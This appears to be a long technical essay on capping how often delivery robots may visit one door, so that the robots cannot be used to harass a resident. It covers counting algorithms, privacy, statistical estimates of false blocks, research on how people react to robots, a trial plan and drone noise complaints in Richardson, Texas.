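| Fixed window: three per calendar day | Monday 23:57, 23:58, 23:59; Tuesday 0:00, 0:01, 0:02 | Three a day |
| Sliding log: three in any 24 hours | Monday 23:57, 23:58, 23:59; Tuesday 23:57, 23:58, 23:59 | Three a day |
| Token bucket: holds two permits, gains one every six hours | Monday 8:00, 8:01, 14:00, 20:00; Tuesday 2:00, 8:00 | Four a day |
| Cooldown: eight hours | Monday 11:00, 19:00; Tuesday 3:00, 11:00 | Three a day |

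The fixed window lets six robots come in five minutes, because the count resets to zero at midnight. Guan describes the same weakness in web servers, where a burst of requests spanning the reset can reach double the limit. If the server uses universal time, the count resets at 4 p.m. in California in winter.

A sliding log stores the time of every visit and ignores those more than 24 hours old, so there is no boundary to exploit. Its usual drawback is memory use. Guan calculates 800 megabytes for a million users with 100 requests each, compared with 16 megabytes for a fixed window. But a door with a cap of three needs only three eight-byte entries, or 24 megabytes for a million doors before database overhead, so an operator has no good reason to choose the fixed window. With that cap, the log still allows three visits in three minutes.

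A token bucket holds up to two permits. Each visit uses one, and a new one arrives every six hours until the bucket is full. Web companies like the method because it tolerates short bursts, and at a door it would let through two couriers who happen to arrive together. But the harasser can make as many as six visits in the first 24 hours, if the last comes exactly a day after the first, and four a day after that. The bucket is full again only after twelve hours without a visit.

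A cooldown spaces visits evenly and works like a bucket that holds one permit. It does not depend on the time of day, so an eight-hour cooldown allows a knock at 3:00. Quiet hours, when no robot may call, have to be a separate rule. Quiet hours from 21:00 to 9:00 reduce the maximum under an eight-hour cooldown from three visits a day to two, for example at 9:00 and 17:00.

Combining rules is standard practice on the web. Polli and colleagues recommend using a short window alongside a long one, and one of Guan's algorithms combines a sliding cap with a minimum interval. The version below adds quiet hours, which match the times when debt collectors should not visit under the Australian guideline. The other numbers are examples.

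```
CAP      = 3 visits in 24 hours
COOLDOWN = 3 hours
QUIET    = 21:00 to 09:00, local time at the door

book(door, arrival):            # arrival = expected time at the door
    lock the log for this door  # handle one order at a time
    if arrival is in QUIET:                       refuse
    near = visits in the log less than 24 hours from arrival
    if near holds CAP visits or more:             refuse
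    if any visit in near is less than COOLDOWN
       from arrival:                              refuse
    add arrival to the log, then allow

if the sender cancels before the robot arrives:   remove the entry
when the robot arrives:                           enter the actual time
```

If the man's times are taken as arrival times, the quiet hours block the 8:00 visit on the eight-visit day. The code allows visits at 9:30, 12:30 and 15:30. The cooldown blocks those at 11:00 and 14:00, and the cap blocks those at 17:00 and 18:30. Each rule blocks at least one visit, which is worth rechecking whenever the numbers change. With a four-hour cooldown, the cap would block nothing on that day, because only three visits would fit between 9:00 and 21:00. The cap would matter only across days. After visits at 12:00, 16:00 and 20:00, for example, it would block one at 9:00 the next morning.

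The code books a visit before the robot leaves because counting on arrival would be too late. Guan illustrates the problem with a counter at 31, where two requests read it at the same moment, both write 32, and one goes uncounted. On a web server, the gap between reading and writing is usually a fraction of a second. If robot visits were counted on arrival, the gap could last the whole journey. Five orders placed within ten minutes would each be checked against an empty log, and five robots would set off. The lock and the early booking prevent this. A late robot should also recheck the rules before the last few meters, ignoring its own booking, so that an order due at 20:50 doesn't lead to a knock at 21:20.

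### Where the counter runs

A counter on the robot works without a connection and can stop the robot at the garden gate. That may be enough for a household robot, provided the owner cannot reset the counter. It fails in a fleet, because eight robots can each make their first visit of the day to the same door.

Wherever it runs, the counter should be ordinary code outside the language model that interprets orders. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) describes a controller for humanoid robots that keeps the latest 20 messages word for word and summarizes everything older. Long histories cost more and made the models comply less well. A morning visit could be missing from such a summary by noon, but a stored list of times would still include it.

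The operator's dispatch system is the natural place for a first version of the counter. It handles every order the company receives, whichever robot goes, and can refuse an order before a robot moves. However, it doesn't count visits by other companies' robots. Three operators that each allow three visits a day would together allow nine, one more than the man in the example wanted.

Only a *shared counter*, to which all operators report, closes that gap, and none of the standards discussed here provides one. Schnuerle (2025), in *Web conference notes, 2025.11.20 (MDS Working Group)*, records a discussion at the Open Mobility Foundation, which maintains the *Mobility Data Specification*. A city can already use the specification to cap one operator's vehicles in any area it draws, but not the total across operators. Capping the total would need an "orchestrator", such as the city, to collect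 every operator's numbers and send out the result. One participant wrote in the chat that individual caps were "not workable". The group was discussing how many robots may be in a place, such as a crosswalk, at once. Counting arrivals over a day would also need an orchestrator, which would have to keep records for longer.

Any central counter will sometimes be unreachable. Guan argues that a web service should then keep running, because losing a few counts does less harm than turning away all legitimate traffic. At a door, a lost count can be worse than a refusal, because it can mean another knock for someone who is already frightened, while a refusal usually just delays a meal. A robot that booked its visit before losing contact can finish the trip, since the log already includes it. New orders should wait, apart from urgent ones such as medicine. Alternatively, the counter could give each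 of three operators one visit a day to use without asking, which would limit the total to three even if every connection failed, but a busy operator could not use another's spare visit.

### The privacy cost of the log

A log of robot visits to every door shows when people tend to be at home and which companies serve them. Participants in *Trip data for delivery robots* worried that trip records would expose customers' regular habits, since most deliveries end at a home or a business. One suggested rounding the destination's coordinates, but later argued that satellite error already blurred them enough. Satellite error does not blur the location in a door counter, because the counter stores the exact address from the order.

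Blurring locations would also break the counter. Schnuerle's notes mention rounding coordinates to two decimal places, or about 1.1 kilometers, and everyone within that distance would share a limit of three visits a day. The Open Mobility Foundation's *Privacy Guide for Cities* (2020) lists blurring among several ways to manage risk. The others, which are collecting less data, deleting it sooner and restricting access, suit a counter better.

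A daily cap needs only a property number and the times of visits in the last 24 hours, not the parcel's contents or the route. A monthly limit needs a month of records, and a rule about repeat senders needs a code for the sender. The operator can replace the property number with a code computed from that number and a secret key. If the formula used no secret key, anyone could run every property number in the country through it and recover the addresses.

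Deleting the log quickly can hurt a stalking victim, because a stalking case depends on proof of a pattern and the log may be the best record of it. A resident should be able to ask the operator to preserve the entries for her door before they expire.

Polli and colleagues warn that if failed requests count toward a limit, a malicious client can probe a server to learn about another user's traffic. A shared count of visits to a door carries a similar risk. If the man has sent one robot today and the system refuses his next because the cap is full, he learns that two other visitors came. Operators should give the same vague answer for every refusal, such as "delivery unavailable at this time", and never display how many visits remain. Repeated probing should count against his account.

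A city that runs a shared counter may also have to disclose what it holds. A new Boston ordinance prompted the foundation's work on delivery data, and Schnuerle's notes record a concern about Massachusetts's strong public records laws. The group considered leaving the data with an outside company. A visit counter would be safer still if it let operators ask whether a particular visit may go ahead and deleted the times on schedule, leaving little to disclose.

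### AgentRob's recommended limits

*AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that comes close to the eight-visit example. It connects an online forum to two robots, a four-legged Unitree Go2 and a humanoid G1. When someone mentions a robot in a post, a language model extracts the command, the robot carries it out, and the software posts a report in reply.

In its discussion of safety, the AgentRob paper recommends per-account limits on commands, caps on how often robots act, and cooldowns between operations. The main loop it published contains none of these. The loop checks the forum every 30 seconds by default and keeps a list of topics it has handled, so that no topic triggers the robot twice. Eight new topics with the same command would still produce eight actions. The pause between checks does not serve as a cooldown between actions, because the loop works through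 all the new topics it finds before pausing again. The paper presents AgentRob as a prototype and acknowledges that its access control is basic filtering.

Adding only the per-account limit would achieve little. AgentRob gives its agents tools to register new forum accounts and switch between accounts while running, so an agent at its limit could continue under another name. The robots' commands specify a direction, a distance and a speed but no address, so they lack the information needed for a count per door. The forum permanently keeps a searchable history of commands and results, which would be useful evidence for a victim but is far more public than a visit counter requires.

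## Choosing the number, and checking that it works

A cap should be higher than the number of visits a door normally receives, or it will block ordinary deliveries. No public dataset records robot visits per door, so an operator has to estimate the number from drone forecasts and household surveys, then correct it with its own records.

### How many visits a door normally gets

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) assessed drone delivery nationwide, it had to assume how many deliveries a day one location would receive. Its *Final Programmatic Environmental Assessment, Finding of No Significant Impact* (2026) describes more than one or two as atypical and uses five a day, or 1,825 a year, as a cautious assumption. The FAA's earlier *Draft Environmental Assessment for Drone Package Delivery in Tolleson, Arizona* (2024), which covers a single Amazon site, assumes between 0.1 and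 4.0 a day.

These figures are expected daily averages over a year, based partly on what drone companies told the FAA, which says the true maximum per location is unknown. A household that received ten deliveries every other day would average five a day, but a daily cap of five would block half of its deliveries. The FAA also says deliveries may accumulate where companies' territories overlap, so one company's records can understate how many a household receives.

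Surveys of parcel and meal deliveries suggest that most doors are much quieter. About a third of households around Seattle received a package on an average weekday in 2025, according to the *Puget Sound Regional Household Travel Survey Program* (2026) from PSRC, the region's planning council. PSRC's *Delivery Trends for the Puget Sound Region* (2023) puts the 2021 share of households at about 5% for food and groceries and about 5% for visits by people doing work at the home. Grocery deliveries and service visits have both fallen since. In Minneapolis and Saint Paul, the Metropolitan Council's *Telework and Telecommuting* reports that 23% of people received a package on a typical weekday in 2023, 1.6% a prepared meal and 0.6% groceries. Those figures count people, not households, which probably explains part of the difference from Seattle.

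The Seattle questionnaire, as PSRC worded it in 2023, asks whether each kind of delivery happened that day and not how many times. Four couriers with four parcels count once. A *Poisson distribution* offers a rough correction. It gives the probability of each possible count when events happen independently of one another at a steady average rate. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k events is:

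```
P(k) = e^(-λ) × λ^k / k!
```

If two thirds of households receive no package on a given day, then e^(-λ) is 2/3 and λ is about 0.41 packages a day. Adding 0.05 visits a day each for meals, groceries and service visits brings the total to about 0.56 visits a day.

Households differ too much for that average to describe them all. In a Perth survey, Transport WA's *Trends and issues* found that 41% of participants received no home deliveries from online orders in a week, 39% received one or two, 13% received three to five, 5% received six to ten and 2% received more. If deliveries followed a single Poisson distribution with 41% of people receiving none, only 6% would receive three or more a week and about one in 3,000 would receive six or more. The survey found 20% and 7%, respectively.

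The calculations below use 1.5 legitimate visits a day, the midpoint of the FAA's "one or two". That is 10.5 a week, which only about the busiest 2% in Perth would reach. Planning for a door this busy is sensible because a cap that works there will rarely cause problems elsewhere.

### What each cap refuses, and what it lets through

At an average of 1.5 legitimate visits a day, the Poisson formula gives a 22.3% chance of no visits, 33.5% of one, 25.1% of two and 12.6% of three. These add up to 93.4%, so visits exceed a cap of three on the remaining 6.6% of days, about 24 days a year. They exceed a cap of five on 0.45% of days, about 1.6 days a year.

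| Daily cap | Days on which legitimate visits exceed it | Such days per year | Legitimate visits refused per year, sliding 24 hours | Most visits a harasser can make per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19.1% | 70 | 170 | 730 |
| 3 | 6.6% | 24 | 74 | 1,095 |
| 4 | 1.9% | 6.8 | 26 | 1,460 |
| 5 | 0.45% | 1.6 | 8 | 1,825 |
| 6 | 0.09% | 0.3 | 2 | 2,190 |

The second and third columns count calendar days. A sliding window is harder to cheat but stricter on innocent households, because a busy evening followed by a busy morning can fill it even when neither date is over the limit. The fourth column allows for this with Erlang's loss formula, which telephone engineers use to work out how often a caller finds every line busy. An allowed visit works like a call that occupies one of the lines for 24 hours. With a cap of c, the share of visits refused is:

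```
share refused = (λ^c / c!) / (1 + λ + λ^2/2! + ... + λ^c/c!)
```

For a cap of three this is 0.5625 divided by 4.1875, or 13.4% of all legitimate visits. For a cap of five it is 1.4%. The formula assumes that customers do not place a refused order again.

The last column shows that a harasser who stays within a cap of five robots a day can send 1,825 a year. Lowering the cap to three still allows 1,095, and the busy household loses 74 deliveries. No daily cap protects the resident well without blocking some of her deliveries.

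Adding a weekly limit of 20 visits works better than using the daily limit alone. It would cut the harasser's maximum from 35 visits a week to 20, or about 1,040 a year. Legitimate visits at the same door would exceed 20 in only 0.28% of calendar weeks, or roughly once in seven years.

Limiting each sender separately brings the largest gain. A household may receive deliveries from a dozen shops, but few outsiders have a reason to send a robot to somebody else's door more than twice a week. A cap of two visits a week, which should not count orders the resident places herself, limits a harasser to 104 visits a year and affects almost nobody else. The door's own limits still apply if the harasser uses several accounts.

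### Clustered orders

The Poisson model underestimates false blocks because orders are not independent. One online purchase can arrive as three parcels from three warehouses. A birthday, an illness or a house move can bring many orders in one week, and the whole street shops before a holiday. The survey figures also miss some of this because they cover only weekdays.

Suppose one day in ten is busy and averages six visits, while the other days average one. The overall average is still 1.5, but visits exceed a cap of three on 10.2% of days instead of 6.6%, and a cap of five on 5.6% of days instead of 0.45%. A household that expected visits to exceed the higher cap once or twice a year would see it happen about 20 times.

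Clustering causes the most trouble for generous caps, which look safest on paper but depend on very busy days being rare. An operator can test for clustering by comparing the average number of daily visits with the variance, since the two are equal in a Poisson distribution. In this example the variance is 3.75, two and a half times the average. An operator whose logs show a similar gap should count the busy days directly instead of using the table.

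### The cap as an alarm

Besides refusing visits, an operator might use the cap to decide which doors to examine more closely. Most of the alarms would then come from legitimate visits. Among 10,000 doors that each average 1.5 legitimate visits a day, about 656 would exceed a cap of three on an ordinary day, and about 45 would exceed a cap of five.

Suppose harassers send enough robots to push five other doors over either cap. A cap of three then produces 661 alarms a day, of which five (0.8%) are real, while a cap of five produces 50, of which five (10%) are real. If each alarm takes a member of staff five minutes, the lower cap creates 55 hours of work a day and the higher one about four. The five harassed doors are an assumption, since nobody knows the true number. If there were only one, about 2% of the alarms from the higher cap would be real.

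A harasser who keeps the door's total at or below the cap raises no alarm. But he can't see how many deliveries the resident will get, so the operator has some chance of noticing him. If he sends three robots a day to a door that averages 1.5 legitimate visits a day, the total exceeds a cap of five on about 19% of days, but at a quiet door he could continue for months.

Repeated high counts at a door are a better sign of harassment than a single high day. If the alarm sounds only when a door gets more than five visits on three days out of seven, the Poisson model predicts one false alarm among the 10,000 doors about every eight months. All five harassed doors would trigger the alarm by the third day. But with the clustered pattern above, the same rule would falsely flag about 50 doors a week, so its value depends on how the operator's customers order. Also requiring that one outside sender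 be responsible for most of the visits would remove many of these false alarms, because a house move brings parcels from many shops.

For the same reason, an alarm should send the case to a person rather than automatically suspend the account. When nine in ten alarms come from innocent activity, such as sending birthday presents, automatic suspension would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

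### How people react to repeated approaches

Traffic figures show how much a limit burdens innocent households, but not how far apart visits must be for a person to tolerate them. Robot researchers have not tested this spacing directly. Their participants agreed to take part and could usually stop the robot, so the findings are only a rough guide to how a frightened person behind a door would react.

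The closest match in form is the study by Gao, Zhu and Zhuang (2026), in *CALM*. A humanoid robot 1.18 meters tall walked toward each of 41 seated people eight times, and they pressed a button when it reached the edge of what felt comfortable. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 centimeters farther away when its arms were stretched fully forward. In the model built on these results, about 80% of people would let the robot come as close as 0.88 to 1.47 meters, depending on the position of its arms. The eight approaches came in random order to separate the effect of the arms from that of repetition, so the results can help decide how near a robot should come but not how often.

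Xu, van der Horst and colleagues (2025) tested a repeated encounter in *Robot-Initiated Social Control of Sedentary Behavior*. A small tabletop robot played a game with each participant, then asked the person to stand up and walk around during a five-minute break. Sixty-six people came back a week later and heard much the same request. The number who never stood up rose from 5 to 18, and average active time fell by about a minute. Xu and colleagues suggest that the novelty had worn off. People did not find the robot especially pushy, rating its threat to their freedom at about 2.5 out of 7. Losing interest in a robot's advice is very different from feeling harassed by it, but the change came after only one repetition, even with a week between requests.

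Other studies suggest the same, but their evidence is weaker. In *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a field study of a coffee-making robot, 42.8% of repeat users began to disengage by walking away or looking at their phones, and 71.43% stopped filming it. Both percentages are sevenths, which suggests a very small group. *Designing Robots for Families* (2026) describes a reminder robot that spent four days in each of eight homes and gave 77 reminders in total, from 2 in one family to 25 in another. One parent reported that a child told it, "shut up, robot". The families thought four days was too short to judge the long-term effects.

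*Persistence of the uncanny valley*, however, found that people rated two robots as less eerie after several interactions, including a very humanlike one that they had found extremely eerie at first. A resident may well get used to delivery robots in general, but she may not get used to the ones her former partner sends, because she is afraid of him and each visit reminds her that he has not stopped.

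Control over when a robot makes contact seems to matter more than the timing itself. In *Designing Robots to Support Parent-Child Connections* (2026), families tried a robot that started contact on its own and one that waited for them. Five families who used live communication worried that the robot that started contact was disruptive and could be annoying, and others felt they had to stay on standby. Families who exchanged recorded messages minded less, and some liked the spontaneity. Even if a robot comes only three times a day, someone who expects another knock at any moment is on standby all day.

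The study closest to an unwanted knock is *In the Wild HRI Scenario*, in which a wheeled robot turned up at office doors without warning. Thirteen people refused to interact with it. One worker went to find the researchers to ask whether she had to take part. In one office, the occupants were very angry to see the robot in their doorway. A cap or cooldown would not have prevented this, because it was the robot's first visit.

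### What this means for the cooldown

None of these studies varied the time between unwanted visits, and no experiment supports a claim that people need three hours, or eight, between knocks. Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023) designed an experiment in which 30 people each completed 15 trials with an interrupting robot, but they varied its distance, its question and whether it spoke at the start of a trial or midway.

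What researchers do have is a model. Gucsi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *User-Aware Collaborative Learning in Human-Robot Interactions*, gave a robot a running estimate of its partner's frustration. Each interruption adds a cost that shrinks as time passes:

```
frustration = sum over past interruptions of c × β^t
```

Here c is the initial annoyance caused by the interruption, t is the time since it happened, and β, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast the annoyance fades. The robot's software then adjusts the total for the person's willingness to be interrupted. For an unwilling person, each further interruption adds more than the one before.

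Seventeen people each assembled pretend burgers with the robot nine times. When the robot used the model, they finished 9.04% faster, needed 20.54% fewer verbal exchanges and reported less frustration than with two other methods. The result supports taking recent interruptions into account. It does not establish the right β for a doorstep, because Gucsi and colleagues assumed the fading rather than measuring it, and their tasks involved a willing partner at a table.

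The unadjusted formula still shows what a cooldown can achieve. Suppose each visit adds 1 to the total annoyance, and half the annoyance fades in six hours. Three visits within a few minutes leave a total of 3.0. Three visits spaced three hours apart leave 2.2 just after the last one, and the eight-visit day leaves 4.7. If the annoyance takes a full day to halve, the three spaced visits leave 2.8, only slightly less than three visits within a few minutes, and the eight-visit day leaves 6.9. Spacing visits therefore helps with irritation that fades within hours, but reducing fear that lasts for days requires fewer visits.

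Meanwhile, the cooldown also turns away legitimate visits. Suppose 1.5 of these a day arrive at random between 9:00 and 21:00. A three-hour cooldown for the whole door, as in the example code for the counter, would by itself turn away about a quarter of them, or 136 a year, which is more than the cap of three turns away. A 30-minute cooldown would turn away about 6%, and most of those visits could happen half an hour later.

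It is better to combine a short cooldown for the door with a long one for each outside sender. Thirty minutes between any two robots prevents a barrage, and three days between visits from the same outside sender gives the resident some peace. Both numbers are judgments, but a mistake in the first delays a robot by half an hour, and a mistake in the second affects only repeat visits by outsiders.

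In an experiment in *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior* (2018), a robot that kept returning to ask a busy person for help waited two minutes and left if the person ignored it. A delivery robot could do the same, without treating the silence as a reason to try again. Residents should also have an easy way to refuse particular visits, because people can want a service without wanting every visit. *When a notification at the right time is not enough*, a review of reminder robots in care, describes a field study in which only a third of older users found the reminders useful and many cancelled them, though users also rated reminders among the robot's best features.

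### A test plan

These calculations suggest a starting point for a trial:

- The door may receive five visits in any 24 hours and 20 in any seven days, at least 30 minutes apart.
- Any one outside sender may make two visits in seven days, at least three days apart.
- No robot calls between 21:00 and 9:00.

The operator should run at least a year of past orders, including the December rush, through the actual counting code and list every visit it would have refused. Days are not independent, so a few busy days at many doors cannot replace a full year. If they were independent, about 17,000 door-days would be enough to measure a refusal rate near 0.45% to within a tenth of a percentage point. The replay should report the busiest 2% of doors separately, since an average over all households would hide most of the false blocks. If an earlier limit was in force, the logs must include the orders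 it refused, or the replay will undercount the visits the new limit would block.

Old logs probably contain little harassment, so to test the limits, staff should act it out at a test door or at the home of a colleague who has agreed. They should decide the expected result of each scenario before the test begins.

| Scenario | Expected result |
|---|---|
| One sender orders eight visits, 90 minutes apart, from 8:00 | One visit, at 9:30 |
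| One sender orders a visit at noon on Monday, Thursday and Sunday | Visits on Monday and Thursday only |
| Different senders order five well-spaced visits a day for a week | Twenty visits in four days, then none until the eighth day |
| Eight senders place orders within ten minutes, all for immediate delivery | One robot sets out, and the others wait or stay put |
| A robot due at 20:50 is running half an hour late | It turns back without knocking |
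| The resident orders from six shops in one day | Five deliveries and one false block, which the log records |

Even if the software passes the third scenario, the people choosing the limit should see that it allows twenty unwanted visits in four days, which would be hard on anyone.

**Run the limit silently, then switch it on.** For the first month the counter should record what it would refuse but let ordinary deliveries continue, while staff check a sample with the residents. A resident's request to stop should take effect from the first day. After that, the operator can enforce the limit in some neighborhoods, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. It should track three measures:

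1. *False blocks*, as a share of all orders that residents placed or confirmed they wanted. The total must include refused orders.
2. *Residual visits*, counted at doors where somebody complained, from the reported sender's first visit until the operator stopped him.
3. *Complaints* about repeated visits, per 10,000 doors served.

The operator will have enough data to judge false blocks within weeks, but may never have enough complaints to judge whether the limit reduces harassment. Suppose residents at five in every 10,000 doors complained of harassment during the trial, and the limit halved that rate. To detect the change reliably, the operator would need about 50 complaints from the neighborhoods without the limit, which would take roughly 100,000 doors there and another 100,000 in neighborhoods with it. Even zero complaints from 10,000 doors would only show, with 95% confidence, that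 the complaint rate is below about three in 10,000. Frightened people may also not complain, and a new reporting button can raise the number of complaints while harassment falls.

The operator should write down in advance which results would change the numbers:

- **Raise the daily cap from five to six** if it refuses more than 2% of wanted orders at the busiest doors for two months in a row. The model predicts 1.4% with a cap of five and 0.4% with six. The weekly limit of 20 would still hold a persistent harasser to the same total.
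- **Lower the daily cap to four** if the replay and the trial both show that four would refuse less than 0.5% of wanted orders at those doors. That would mean they are quieter than the model assumes.
- **Tighten the sender limit** if staff confirm even two cases in which one person harassed a resident while staying within it. Lowering the door's cap would be the wrong response, because it would take deliveries from every household and still leave that sender his two visits a week.
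- **Shorten the door's cooldown** if more than one wanted delivery in 20 arrives late because of it and no staged or real barrage has depended on the full 30 minutes.

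## Limiting noise: counting sounds and adding up sound energy

A limit on visits covers only part of the noise that robots make at a home. A robot can sound a horn for a full minute during one visit, and people can hear a drone from every yard along its route even if it approaches none of them. An operator can limit noise directly by capping either the number of noise events or the total sound energy that reaches a place.

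A limit on the number of sounds counts a soft chime the same as a siren. A limit on total sound energy accounts for both loudness and duration, but it can still allow a great many quiet sounds. American aviation regulators have applied an energy total to delivery drones, and their figures show how much repeated noise it allows around a home.

### How a day of sound becomes one number

The *day-night average sound level* (DNL) is a 24-hour average of sound energy, in decibels, that counts each night event as ten daytime ones. It is calculated from each event's *sound exposure level* (SEL), the constant sound level that would deliver all of the event's sound energy in one second. A long, quiet hover can therefore have a higher SEL than a short, loud pass.

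The FAA used this method in its July 2026 assessment of drone delivery. For repeated events with the same SEL, the arithmetic is:

```
N   = day events + evening events + 10 × night events
DNL = SEL + 10 × log10(N) − 49.4
```

Day runs from 7:00 to 19:00, evening from 19:00 to 22:00, and night from 22:00 to 7:00. Evening events count once, although a California version of the measure counts each as three. The 49.4 is ten times the logarithm of 86,400, the number of seconds in a day, and subtracting it averages the sound energy over the whole day. If any part of a delivery falls in the night hours, the FAA counts the whole delivery as a nighttime delivery. The same rule would suit a robot that arrives at 21:58 and leaves at 22:02.

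At 33 feet from the drop point, one daytime drone delivery a day produces a day-night average sound level (DNL) of 48.8 dB. The FAA based that figure on the highest sound exposure level among 11 drone models. Five daytime deliveries a day raise the DNL by ten times the base-10 logarithm of five, or 7.0 dB, to 55.8 dB. Each doubling of the number of deliveries adds about 3 dB.

| Deliveries to one address in 24 hours | N | DNL at 33 feet |
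|---|---|---|
| 5 by day | 5 | 55.8 dB |
| 4 at night | 40 | 64.8 dB |
| 41 by day | 41 | 64.9 dB |
| 50 by day | 50 | 65.8 dB |

### What a 65-decibel line permits

The FAA considers a noise increase significant if it is at least 1.5 dB and the resulting DNL at a home, school or other sensitive place is 65 dB or more. The agency must then prepare a full environmental impact statement unless the operator reduces the noise first, but 65 dB is not a cap.

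In a neighborhood with little other aircraft noise, the drones alone would have to produce a DNL of about 65 dB to reach the limit. That allows 41 daytime deliveries to one address, or one every 22 minutes from 7:00 to 22:00, each lasting 30 to 90 seconds. At night it allows four. Near an airport, where the DNL might already be 63.5 dB, it would allow about 12 by day. A resident who had not ordered the deliveries would call even 12 a day harassment.

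A quieter drone could make even more deliveries. ESA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025), a consultancy's report for the FAA's reviews, gives a formula for the SEL of a delivery at different distances. The result at 33 feet is about 90.5 dB, so Amazon's drone could make roughly 240 daytime deliveries to one yard, or about one every four minutes for fifteen hours, before the DNL reached 65 dB.

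The FAA also averages noise over a year. If somebody sent 100 drones a day to one address for thirty days and none for the other eleven months, the resident would get 3,000 unwanted deliveries in a month. The annual DNL at 33 feet would still be about 58 dB, which is 7 dB below the line, even for the loudest drones in the assessment.

Knocks add very little to the DNL. Assuming each knock reaches the person inside with an SEL of 75 dB, the eight knocks in the former-partner example add up to a DNL of 35 dB. Reaching 65 dB would take more than 8,000 knocks, one every six seconds from 7:00 to 22:00.

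The FAA designed its test to decide which projects need more environmental study, not to stop harassment. It would be a mistake for a robot operator to adopt 65 dB as its noise limit and assume that this protects the person at the door.

### Fifty-two drones on a slow day

Residents of the Dallas suburb of Richardson, Texas, have lived under a busy drone route since December 2025. Amazon's 83-pound drones carry parcels of up to five pounds from a warehouse there to addresses within 7.5 miles. This is nuisance rather than harassment, since nobody is trying to frighten the neighbors, but it shows how people react to a sound that is lawful, brief and repeated all day.

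A local church made the first complaint on December 16, according to the Dallas Observer, and neighborhood groups followed a month later. One resident, Jonathan Pace, bought a tracker that picks up the identification signals drones must broadcast. Inside Climate News' *Drone Delivery Could Cut Pollution. Can Communities Live With the Noise?* reported that his screenshots showed nearly nine drones an hour between 10:00 and 16:00 on one January day. Some appeared to fly as low as 135 feet, although Amazon had told residents to expect 150.

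Amazon then raised its minimum altitude in the area to 200 feet and later to 225, and moved flights away from Pace's neighborhood. Pace said things improved, though his tracker still recorded some flights below the promised height. Amazon attributed those readings to downdraft, but Pace did not believe that explanation.

Under the FAA's altitude correction, raising flights from 150 to 225 feet makes each pass about 2.2 dB quieter, which lowers the DNL as much as cancelling 40% of the flights would. People below still hear nearly the same number of drones, though quieter passes may be enough for some of them. Nikki Anderson, who lives near the warehouse, said in FOX 4's *Richardson residents protest loud, low-flying Amazon delivery drones* that flights at 300 feet or more probably wouldn't bother her household.

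Rerouting drones helps one address at the expense of another, and sometimes fails to help even the first. Khaleej Times' *Fast delivery vs peace and privacy* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes Kristi Graham's complaint about drones over her backyard, where her family swims and barbecues. She says Amazon changed the route, and the drones now pass the front of her house. In CBS News' *Amazon drone delivery service drawing noise complaints from Richardson residents*, another resident said that some homes get hundreds of flights a day while a neighbor across the street may get none. The FAA's assessment expects operators to vary their flight paths to minimize flights over any one place, but Richardson residents call theirs a drone highway.

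In September 2026 another resident, Stephanie Puri, recorded 52 drones over her home on what she called a slow day. Three of them flew between 150 and 170 feet up, low enough to distract her indoors. ESA puts the SEL of Amazon's drone at 63.7 dB when it passes at 200 feet. If all 52 had passed at that height, her DNL from drones would have been about 31.5 dB. Reaching 65 dB would take more than 2,000 times as many flights. A cap on approaches would not have counted any of the 52, because none was on its way to her.

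The FAA had found in July that drone delivery would have no significant effect on people in her position. The finding covers up to 1,150 deliveries a day from one hub and, separately, up to 1,150 a day routed over any one home. Each drone flies out and back, so a home could have up to 2,300 passes a day, or one every 23 seconds from 7:00 to 22:00. The FAA considers that many flights over one spot highly unlikely. The threshold comes from the energy calculation, and an operator that wants to exceed it needs a more detailed noise analysis but may not have to reduce its flights.

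### The replies from Amazon and the city

Amazon told the Times that customers' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that fewer than 1% of inquiries about the program this year concerned noise. That percentage is weak evidence because inquiries come from customers across the whole delivery area and are presumably mostly about parcels, while the people under the busiest routes are a small group and may not be customers.

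The company also compared the sound to a window fan on low and said that a delivery is quieter than a passing car. A federal filing gives the SEL, which includes the energy of the whole delivery, as 92.1 dB measured 25 feet away. DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, cited this figure to dispute the company's claims but mistook it for the level at the loudest moment. If the sound were steady and lasted 90 seconds, its level would be about 73 dB. An operator setting a ceiling on loudness has to use the maximum level, which is what a sound meter shows at the loudest instant, rather than the SEL.

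The city mostly answered that it lacks the power to act. The City of Richardson's *Drone Delivery*, a page of questions and answers, explains that federal law controls airspace and directs complaints to Amazon and the FAA. The city does control zoning, and its rules allow deliveries only between 7:00 and 20:00. Anderson asked unsuccessfully for shorter hours or fewer days. In April, the council followed legal advice and declined to pursue rezoning the warehouse site. The mayor pro tem, Ken Hutchenrider, told CBS News that the noise of a drone passing over is "very, very short, and very, very brief."

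The residents are complaining about the number of passes, which neither Hutchenrider's reply nor Amazon's addresses. Hutchenrider is right about each individual pass, and so is Amazon when it calls the sound "minimal and short-lived". DroneXL points out that Amazon raised its altitude in Richardson without a new rule, because the FAA's existing approval already allowed it. Amazon could limit flights over each home in the same way.

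### Whether people react to energy, peaks or numbers

The FAA's assessment lists the number of noise events as a factor in how people perceive noise, along with loudness, pitch and how far a sound stands out from the background. It also notes that drones make a lot of high-pitched sound, which people can pick out more easily. DNL includes the number of events only through their total energy, so one event can count as much as ten that are each 10 dB quieter.

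For annoyance near airports, that trade works fairly well. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Survey of Noise Attitudes 2014* (2017) compared average daytime sound energy with counts of flights louder than 65 or 70 dB, and found no evidence that the counts predicted annoyance better. This supports using energy totals, but loud flights and high averages tend to occur together around an airport, so such a survey can't easily separate their effects. It is also little guide to a street where the only intrusion is a handful of knocks.

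The FAA's *Neighborhood Environmental Survey* (2021) found that roughly two thirds of people exposed to a DNL of 65 dB near 20 American airports were highly annoyed by aircraft noise. Regulators could protect people better by keeping the energy total as the measure but setting the limit lower. But a limit that restricted the 52 drones at 31.5 dB would have to be so low that ordinary traffic noise would far exceed it.

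Sleep depends more clearly on individual sounds. The World Health Organization's *Guidelines for Community Noise* (1999) advises that, for good sleep, indoor sound should not exceed about 45 dB more than 10 to 15 times a night. Averaging the sound level over the night can hide the problem, because a sound that wakes somebody at 3:00 does harm even if the rest of the night is silent.

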